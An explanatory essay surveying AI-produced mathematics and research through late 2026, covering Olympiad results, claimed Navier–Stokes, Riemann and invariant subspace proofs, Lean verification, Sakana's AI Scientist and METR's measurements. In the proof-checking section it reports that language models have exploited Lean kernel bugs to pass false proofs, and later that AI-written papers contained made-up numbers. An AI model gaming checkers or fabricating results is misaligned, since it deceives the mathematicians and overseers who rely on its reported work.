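| December 2026 | Invariant subspace problem | An unreleased Claude model |

### The Olympiad and the bet

AlphaProof wrote its 2024 proofs in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the system took up to three days on some of them. The 2025 models read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the contest's time limit. The models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five problems but not the sixth, which gave them the minimum score for gold.

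That result won Yudkowsky a bet, in the last year it allowed, against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress. In the winter of 2021–22, Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. They bet reputation, measured in bits. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit if an AI won gold by then, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits, if none did.

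Yudkowsky was more optimistic than Christiano, which is consistent with his doubt that a bigger GPT-3 could do science. The bet allowed any kind of AI, and he already thought mathematics was shallower than science. Christiano had also given an AI less than a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, and in 2025 every AI did fail it (problem 6).

The forecasting blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that several systems solved all six problems a year later. In January, its author had given about an 80% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of 2026. Olympiad problems are still a limited test, because each has a fairly short solution that uses school-level tools, and the people who set it already know that solution.

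### Open problems and failure rates

That limitation does not apply to problems that nobody has solved. According to the history on Lean's website, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 in April 2026 to find a new proof about off-diagonal Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the smallest group size that guarantees either a certain number of mutual acquaintances or a certain number of mutual strangers, and "off-diagonal" means that the two numbers differ. In May, an OpenAI model resolved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

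By mid-August, Planned Obsolescence had counted more than a dozen open questions that AI agents had answered with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Quanta Magazine put the number at 377, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Williams instead counts 706 significant results.

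Neither count gives a success rate, because both leave out the models' failed attempts. First Proof, a trial that a group of mathematicians ran in February 2026, gives a better idea of how often models succeed. The mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. In the organizers' tests, publicly available models solved two of the ten with one attempt at each.

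OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model and at first thought that six of its proofs were probably right, but one of those turned out to be wrong. Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, offered answers to six of the ten. Most of the experts who read those answers accepted them, although they disagreed about one. Success rates of 50% to 60% are impressive for new research questions, but OpenAI's error shows that a company's own mathematicians can mistake a wrong proof for a right one.

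### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in Lean spells out every definition and step in code. A small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules, so a reader can trust the conclusion without understanding the argument. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have examined.

The kernel doesn't check whether a theorem means what its author intended. If a theorem assumes that some number is both even and odd, any conclusion follows. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) warned that AI systems could use such quirks to make a proof look believable. Rute also thought that every added *axiom*, a statement Lean accepts without proof, makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

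In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suggested four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. Torres lists them:

1. Does the formal statement match the one mathematicians had in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

The last question has a practical basis, since language models have already used such bugs to get false proofs past Lean's kernel, as Kruer notes in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. The usual protection is to check the proof with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, because these are unlikely to share a bug. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for questions 3 and 4 on many of OpenAI's October results.

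### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow must stay smooth forever or can "blow up", with some quantity such as its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for roughly 90 years when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an internal system had proved blow-up is possible.

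In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem requires a proof of smoothness to work without a force but lets a counterexample include one. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* calls this a controversial loophole, though the proof seems eligible for the prize.

The strategy came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it by writing the equation as

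N(u) = f,

where u is the flow, f is the outside force and N stands for the laws of motion. The construction starts with a smooth flow and adds a fast, small-scale ripple. This needs a small correction to the force. The next round adds a faster ripple to the result, and so on. If the ripples stay large enough while the corrections to the force shrink quickly enough, the flow blows up in the limit although the total force stays smooth.

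To keep all the derivatives of the force under control, the corrections must shrink faster than any power of the frequency grows. A ripple with frequency λ has slopes about λ times its height, and each further derivative multiplies the size by about λ again. The method can meet this condition because the slower part of the flow amplifies each new ripple exponentially, as Tao (2026) explains in a social media post. A ripple can therefore start very small and still dominate just before the blow-up.

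OpenAI used a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra and ran about 10,000 agents (copies of the model working on the task) in parallel, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, says the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have done about 100 years of continuous work in total. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost of the 166-page paper at about $15 million or more.

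OpenAI had set agents to work on all six Millennium Prize problems that were still open, and on a few other important problems. In September it announced a solution to one of the six. That is an extraordinary success, but the same system, with an enormous budget, failed to solve most of the problems.

The Lean check confirms that the theorem is true but not that the argument in the 166-page written proof works, because an AI that translates a proof into Lean can repair or replace a step along the way. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one.

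In November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a stronger result that needs no outside force. It also relied heavily on AI. They used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats the same pattern at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes this as one of the approaches mathematicians expected to work.

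### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year before OpenAI's announcement. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August 2026. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and launched its own effort in response.

Buckmaster published a complaint, which Willison summarizes. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its model the first prompt, and the company eventually agreed that it had done so after information about the pair's work had reached the company. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had been trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, and it did not answer when Buckmaster asked again about training.

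*OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. OpenAI offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let Buckmaster write the paper about its result, but it would not accept Alpöge as a coauthor because Alpöge works for a competitor. The two mathematicians released their drafts early, while still rewriting what they called "the worst writeup we had ever seen in the history of mathematics".

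On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter objecting that AI companies put speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*).

The dispute matters for judging the model as well as for fairness. If OpenAI's model had learned from the pair's drafts, it would have needed fewer ideas of its own. Even a rumour helps, because a searcher then has reason to think a solution exists and is within reach. OpenAI's proof still went beyond what Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved by early September, which was blow-up for three simpler equations but not for Navier–Stokes itself. Tao thought that extending their method looked very feasible, so the model may have completed the last stage of a plan that people had mostly worked out. Both sides agree that they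 built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as one counts upwards, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below any given number. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that this estimate is never far off. For any x above 2,657, the error is less than

√x · ln x / (8π).

Below a trillion, for example, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula allows an error of at most about 1.1 million. The hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero only at points on a single line, apart from some easily described exceptions.

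Anthropic had tried the problem before. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result on a related problem about the distribution of primes. Anthropic reports that Claude then volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called the result significant progress but said the hypothesis was no closer to being proved.

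On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), the work took from 6 October to 16 November. The announcement surprised most observers. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and a panel of experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

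The starting point was Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a simpler version of the hypothesis, for curves over finite number systems. The method bounds the number of points on a curve by building a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at each point. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each point, there are at most d/m points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 with a zero repeated 50 times at each point allows at most 20 points.

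For the original hypothesis, nobody knew what a repeated zero should correspond to. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, moving the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. The proof was therefore a collaboration between Claude and an expert number theorist, unlike the October results, which mostly took one prompt. Anthropic does not seem to have published how many agents or how much computing the search took.

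Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, which contains about 17 million lines and 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument yet.

Volunteers from the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the proof in about a day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through Buzzard's four questions. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the Mathlib statement, and several kernels accepted the proof.

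Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) points out that Claude wrote one of those kernels, con-leche. Relying on con-leche alone would be a worry, but Lean's own kernel and checkers by other programmers agreed with it, and it comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

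### The invariant subspace problem

In December, Anthropic published a much shorter proof. A rotation of ordinary space leaves every point on its axis in place, so the axis is an *invariant subspace*, a smaller flat piece of the space that the rotation maps into itself. The invariant subspace problem is whether something similar must exist in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that can have infinitely many dimensions.

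An *operator* moves every point of the space according to a linear rule, and it is bounded if it never stretches lengths by more than some fixed factor. The problem is whether every bounded operator on a complex, separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Such a subspace always exists in a complex space whose number of dimensions is finite and greater than one.

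An internal Claude model proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, contrasts the paper's five pages with a century of research. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Their part was therefore much smaller than Alpöge's in the Riemann proof.

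Go Check Yourself, which audits such results, rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three kernels, all of which accepted it. It also checked that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. This matters because mathematicians found counterexamples decades ago in Banach spaces, a broader class with lengths but not necessarily angles. Per Enflo, who built the first counterexample, posted a paper in 2023 arguing that there are none in Hilbert spaces.

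### Which ingredients made the difference

The models that produced these results were trained with reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, whereas GPT-3 had only pretraining. They also wrote long reasoning, and in several cases many copies worked at once. Only some of the results help to separate the effects of these factors.

A system built specially for mathematics turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaProof learned from attempts that Lean had scored, but its successors at the 2025 Olympiad were general-purpose language models that didn't use Lean during the contest. OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. From what the companies have said, the models behind the three famous results are also stronger versions of ordinary chat and coding models.

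The base model probably mattered a great deal, though the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's successes in the autumn of 2026 came during the sharpest fall in its loss, and the company wrote of a "step change in performance of our internal model". Alpöge and Buckmaster, using older OpenAI models and Claude, had taken almost a year to get close to the same goal. But OpenAI also had far more computing power and knew that someone might have succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the model.

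Parallel attempts are just as hard to assess. Most of what the agents try fails. In 2026, one AI system wrote 31 million tokens to produce a roughly 35-page paper and a Lean proof, and all 650 ideas from its first round failed. Kruer suspects that this kind of search depends more on how many agents run than on how well each one reasons. Kruer's evidence comes from computer security, where small open models reproduced a leading model's discoveries. But reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the searcher already knows there is something to find.

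If a system is shallow and succeeds through quantity, as in Yudkowsky's picture, its results should collapse when the search is cut back. A few runs on the same problem would test this, for example one using the Navier–Stokes model with 100 agents instead of 10,000, and one using an older model with all 10,000. No company has published such a comparison.

Proof checkers seem to have played a smaller part in the Navier–Stokes search than one might expect. OpenAI's agents reached their solution before it was formalized in Lean, so Lean apparently confirmed a finished proof rather than rejecting thousands of bad ones during the search. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had probably taught the model to recognize bad steps without a proof checker.

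### New concepts or new combinations

Yudkowsky considered inventing new ways to represent a question a sign of depth. In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure" it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that had seemed unrelated.

From what is known so far, the proof seems mainly to connect existing ideas. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, but using one to imitate the other was new, and Alpöge says the idea came from Claude. Other number theorists have discussed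 what the proof's new ideas could lead to, but nobody can yet explain the argument from beginning to end, so these judgements may change.

The Navier–Stokes results are less new in this sense, since one extends a human method and the other follows an expected route. It is harder to say how new the invariant subspace proof is. Go Check Yourself describes the operator as built from stacked, tiny shifting blocks, and shifts are among the most familiar operators in the subject. But experts had known about shifts for generations without finding this arrangement. The proof is also only five pages long, too short to rely much on the accumulation of known results that might explain a proof of 250,000 pages.

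Human mathematicians mostly combine known ideas too. If a new connection between old fields counts as deep when a person finds it, it should also count when a model finds it. Yudkowsky seems to have treated the Riemann proof as more than a success for shallow search. In 2021 he thought a machine might prove the ABC conjecture by combining memorized patterns, but after Alpöge's announcement he called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

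He also expected a deep thinker to choose its own questions, but there is little evidence that AI models do this. People had posed all three famous problems long before. The closest to an exception is Claude's August result, which the model reached while trying to prove something else and judged worth writing up.

Some mathematicians think the number of solved problems is the wrong thing to measure. Tao sees solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, he warned that an AI solution to Navier–Stokes could spoil the problem as a source of further advances (Tao, 2026). A proof that nobody understands removes the incentive to look for a better one without providing the insight people hoped to gain from working on the problem.

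Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result a "Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the 1997 match in which a computer beat the world chess champion. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) discuss this comparison and ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as people have said of chess and Go. Ngo had already likened mathematics to Go in 2021. Unlike a win at Go, which is complete in itself, a proof contains ideas that mathematicians want to reuse elsewhere.

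### Whether mathematics is the easiest case

Kruer argues that pure mathematics is the best possible case for AI agents. A theorem's statement is already an exact specification, which mathematicians have examined for decades, and checking the result in Lean takes little effort. In most other work, writing a specification that exact would take experts longer than doing the job, and people can't review everything that thousands of agents produce. On this view, we can infer little about messier subjects from success in mathematics.

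The uneven progress of 2026 supports this. Planned Obsolescence found AI well ahead of its January forecasts in mathematics but only roughly on track in organizing events and making videos. In August, AI agents were still very far from being able to organize a wedding for 100 guests, although the author thought there was an obvious market for it. Williams also thinks the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding.

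One reply is that a checker only tests proofs and can't suggest them. Mathematicians have had Lean since 2013 and a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis for much longer, but they still haven't proved it. There are too many possible arguments for a blind search to succeed, even with a perfect checker. The models must therefore have been good at selecting promising ideas, and that ability could be useful in subjects without a checker.

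The 2025 Olympiad models and First Proof provide another reply, because the models wrote ordinary proofs, judged by people, and did well without a formal specification or a proof checker at the time of answering. They still benefited from the exactness of mathematics, since the questions had definite answers and training on similar problems had been easy. OpenAI's AI-generated solutions to well-defined calculations in theoretical physics go beyond mathematics but share this advantage.

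Mathematicians also need to explain their results, and no program can check an explanation. When Planned Obsolescence suggested that AI could now write a paper fit for a top journal, several people replied that AI agents could find the proofs for such a paper but couldn't explain them well enough to write it unaided.

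## Machine-written research outside mathematics

Outside mathematics, no program can certify that a paper is right. Reviewers read a paper's argument but seldom repeat its experiments, so a paper can pass review and still be wrong. The systems built to write papers combine language models with tools and programmed workflows, and most also use reinforcement learning. Their results are mainly relevant to the looser version of Yudkowsky's forecast, which allowed any way of using such systems. That version's five-year period is now ending.

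### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a program that produces whole machine-learning papers by giving existing language models a series of tasks. According to *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?* (2026), the first version proposed an idea, ran experiments, analysed the results and wrote the paper, always in that order. For each topic, people gave it working code to modify. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper.

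Outside researchers who tried the program found serious errors. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) report in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding mistakes. It labeled long-established methods as new, and some of its papers contained made-up numbers. They add that the most positive reviewers had not tested the program and relied on Sakana's own information.

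A later version, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, can write its own starting code. It works as follows:

1. It builds up a list of research ideas in a field that people choose, each with a plan for experiments. It then searches a database of papers and discards ideas that are too close to existing work.
2. It writes a simple version of the experiment, tunes the settings, carries out the main plan, and finally removes parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. At each of these stages it tries many variants of the code, and the best one becomes the starting point for the next stage.
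3. It writes the paper section by section from its notes and graphs, and searches for relevant citations over 20 rounds.
4. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, grades the result.

### What reviewers accepted

Sakana submitted three of these papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. It reported a negative result, which suited a workshop about ideas that had not worked. The other two papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

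One success in three overstates how often the program succeeds, because people picked the most promising outputs at every stage. They also checked that the code ran and did what the idea required, so they deserve some credit for whatever the papers got right. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%, and Sakana's own researchers judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. They often saw faults in the program's work, such as underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, experimental errors and inaccurate citations. But the submissions used models from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do with the same workflow.

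Yamada and colleagues found that papers improve when the program uses a newer model or runs more experiments. They judged the papers by the Automated Reviewer's grades, so the finding depends on what those grades measure. The table compares the Automated Reviewer's decisions with those of human reviewers. The first row comes from a 2021 experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which two groups of people judged the same submissions.

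| Reviewer | Share of rejected papers it would accept | Share of accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| A second group of people | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017 to 2024 | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 52% | 17% |

The Automated Reviewer agrees with human decisions about as often as people agree with each other, averaged over accepted and rejected papers, but it is far more lenient. People had rejected 56% of the papers in the 2025 sample and, by calculation from these figures, about 44% of the papers that the Automated Reviewer accepted. Higher grades mean that the AI Scientist's papers look more like papers that pass review, not that their claims are more often true.

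The human figures support Yudkowsky's distrust of review, since the second group rejected about half of what the first group accepted. Reviewers can also fail to notice that a paper's claim doesn't follow from its results. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that AI scientists sometimes defend general claims that their own data contradict.

### Physics problems with unpublished answers

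Questions with known but unpublished answers test correctness better. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 of these for *TheoPhysEval* from theoretical physicists, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed some of its parameters, so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. The researchers turned the answers into numbers so that they could grade them without judging a written argument.

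The agents could run code, received no hints, and had eight hours for most problems. The researchers tested each agent once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. In a single run on 50 problems, 49 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 90% to nearly 100%. Some experts had used AI tools while working out their own solutions, so the researchers could not rule out that a company's models had seen parts of those solutions.

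With web search, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved it either. The researchers first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's other answers wrong, but when consulted, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions matched the model's answers. GPT-6 Astra can't have copied the experts' original answers in those cases, because those answers were wrong. The researchers may have checked disagreements more carefully than agreements, but two separate calculations seldom arrive at the same wrong number.

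One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come out of it, in four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a published paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them. Suvrat Raju, who coauthored both that paper and TheoPhysEval, needed about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Yudkowsky expected shallow systems to fail in this way, just outside their examples. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 adapted the formulas correctly.

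Most agents did about as well without web search, although many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run improved this kind of knowledge more than anything else, so scale probably helped here too. The comparison can't show how much scale helped, because the five models also differ in nearly everything else.

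### What a well-defined calculation leaves out

Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems because they use known methods to extend a known result. The answers are new and sometimes publishable, but none is a breakthrough. In theoretical physics, a concrete calculation comes only after someone has built a theory, found a question worth asking of it, and turned that question into something a person or computer can calculate.

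When the original calculation turns out to be too hard, a good physicist looks for a simpler one that is still interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents were poor at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest new problems, they dwelt on details that physicists found dull. The researchers could not quantify these impressions, and they accept that other physicists may have had different experiences.

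Still, a correct and sometimes publishable result for under $3 nearly meets the looser version of the 2021 forecast. Only the write-up remains, which is routine for language models. By the stricter standard, which requires new questions or concepts, the experts had already made the essential contribution by choosing the problem.

### Reproducing published results

CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper by rerunning the analysis with the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

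Rerunning an analysis takes less insight than persistence with old software and missing instructions. It doesn't establish that a paper is right. If the original researchers chose a misleading comparison or collected biased data, a perfect reproduction gives the same wrong conclusion. But models that can rerun analyses cheaply could help reviewers, who rarely have time to do so themselves.

### How long a task a model can complete

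METR's time horizon offers a way to compare models on longer work. METR times skilled people on each task, runs each model on the task six times, and fits a curve of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which its chance of success is 50%), and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. With b = 0.86, for example, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of 8-hour tasks and 12% of 400-hour tasks.

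The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. It also averages over large differences between tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Anthropic puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 40 minutes for o1, which came out between the two. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks.

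In November, METR added much longer tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. At least on software tasks with clear goals, the best models have now reached the length, a week or more, at which Ngo thought a shallow agent might lose its way.

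The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 hours or 92.

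METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. They are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project would need less time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These are extrapolations, not METR's own measurements of the same models, but the gap is large enough that a "week-long" horizon is a poor guide to a week of real research.

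METR's update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had a similar experience when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capability index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

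### AI systems that do AI research

Machine learning is well suited to automated research because its experiments run on computers. The best evidence on such research also comes from this field, because the companies that build the models use them for this work every day.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make the program run faster without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People set the goal and the measure of success, and Claude could test an idea by running the code.

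In another experiment, Anthropic's agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, which was how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The score was

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments. But the method didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so a nearly perfect score did not mean that the agents had found a general solution.

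Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had made a bad choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of the session, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's choice better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between the two models is more informative, though it depends on one Claude model's assessment of another.

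The company's broadest estimate has the same weakness. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this figure, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure also depends on how the raters divide up the work. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks but contribute less than a quarter of the progress if people keep the tasks that matter most.

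If Claude took over the estimated 26% of the work without taking any human time, and nothing else changed, people would finish the remaining 74% in 74% of the time, and research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because experiments have to wait for computing time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For an independent assessment, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes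 the figures.

The published estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that the index was rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

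METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, that share means AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a much lower factor for the year, 1.15 to 1.3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, so a one-time gain from reinforcement learning could explain part of it.

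Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR also ran a small controlled trial, randomly assigning participants Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and giving them eight hours to make a program for further training of a language model run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this cleaner evidence than the company's trends, but the trial was a pilot with a single task that had an easily measured goal.

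All of this research still involved people. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks that a program can check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic likewise thinks people still have an advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. Choosing problems is also on Yudkowsky's list of what makes a thinker deep.

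### Hypotheses that experiments confirmed

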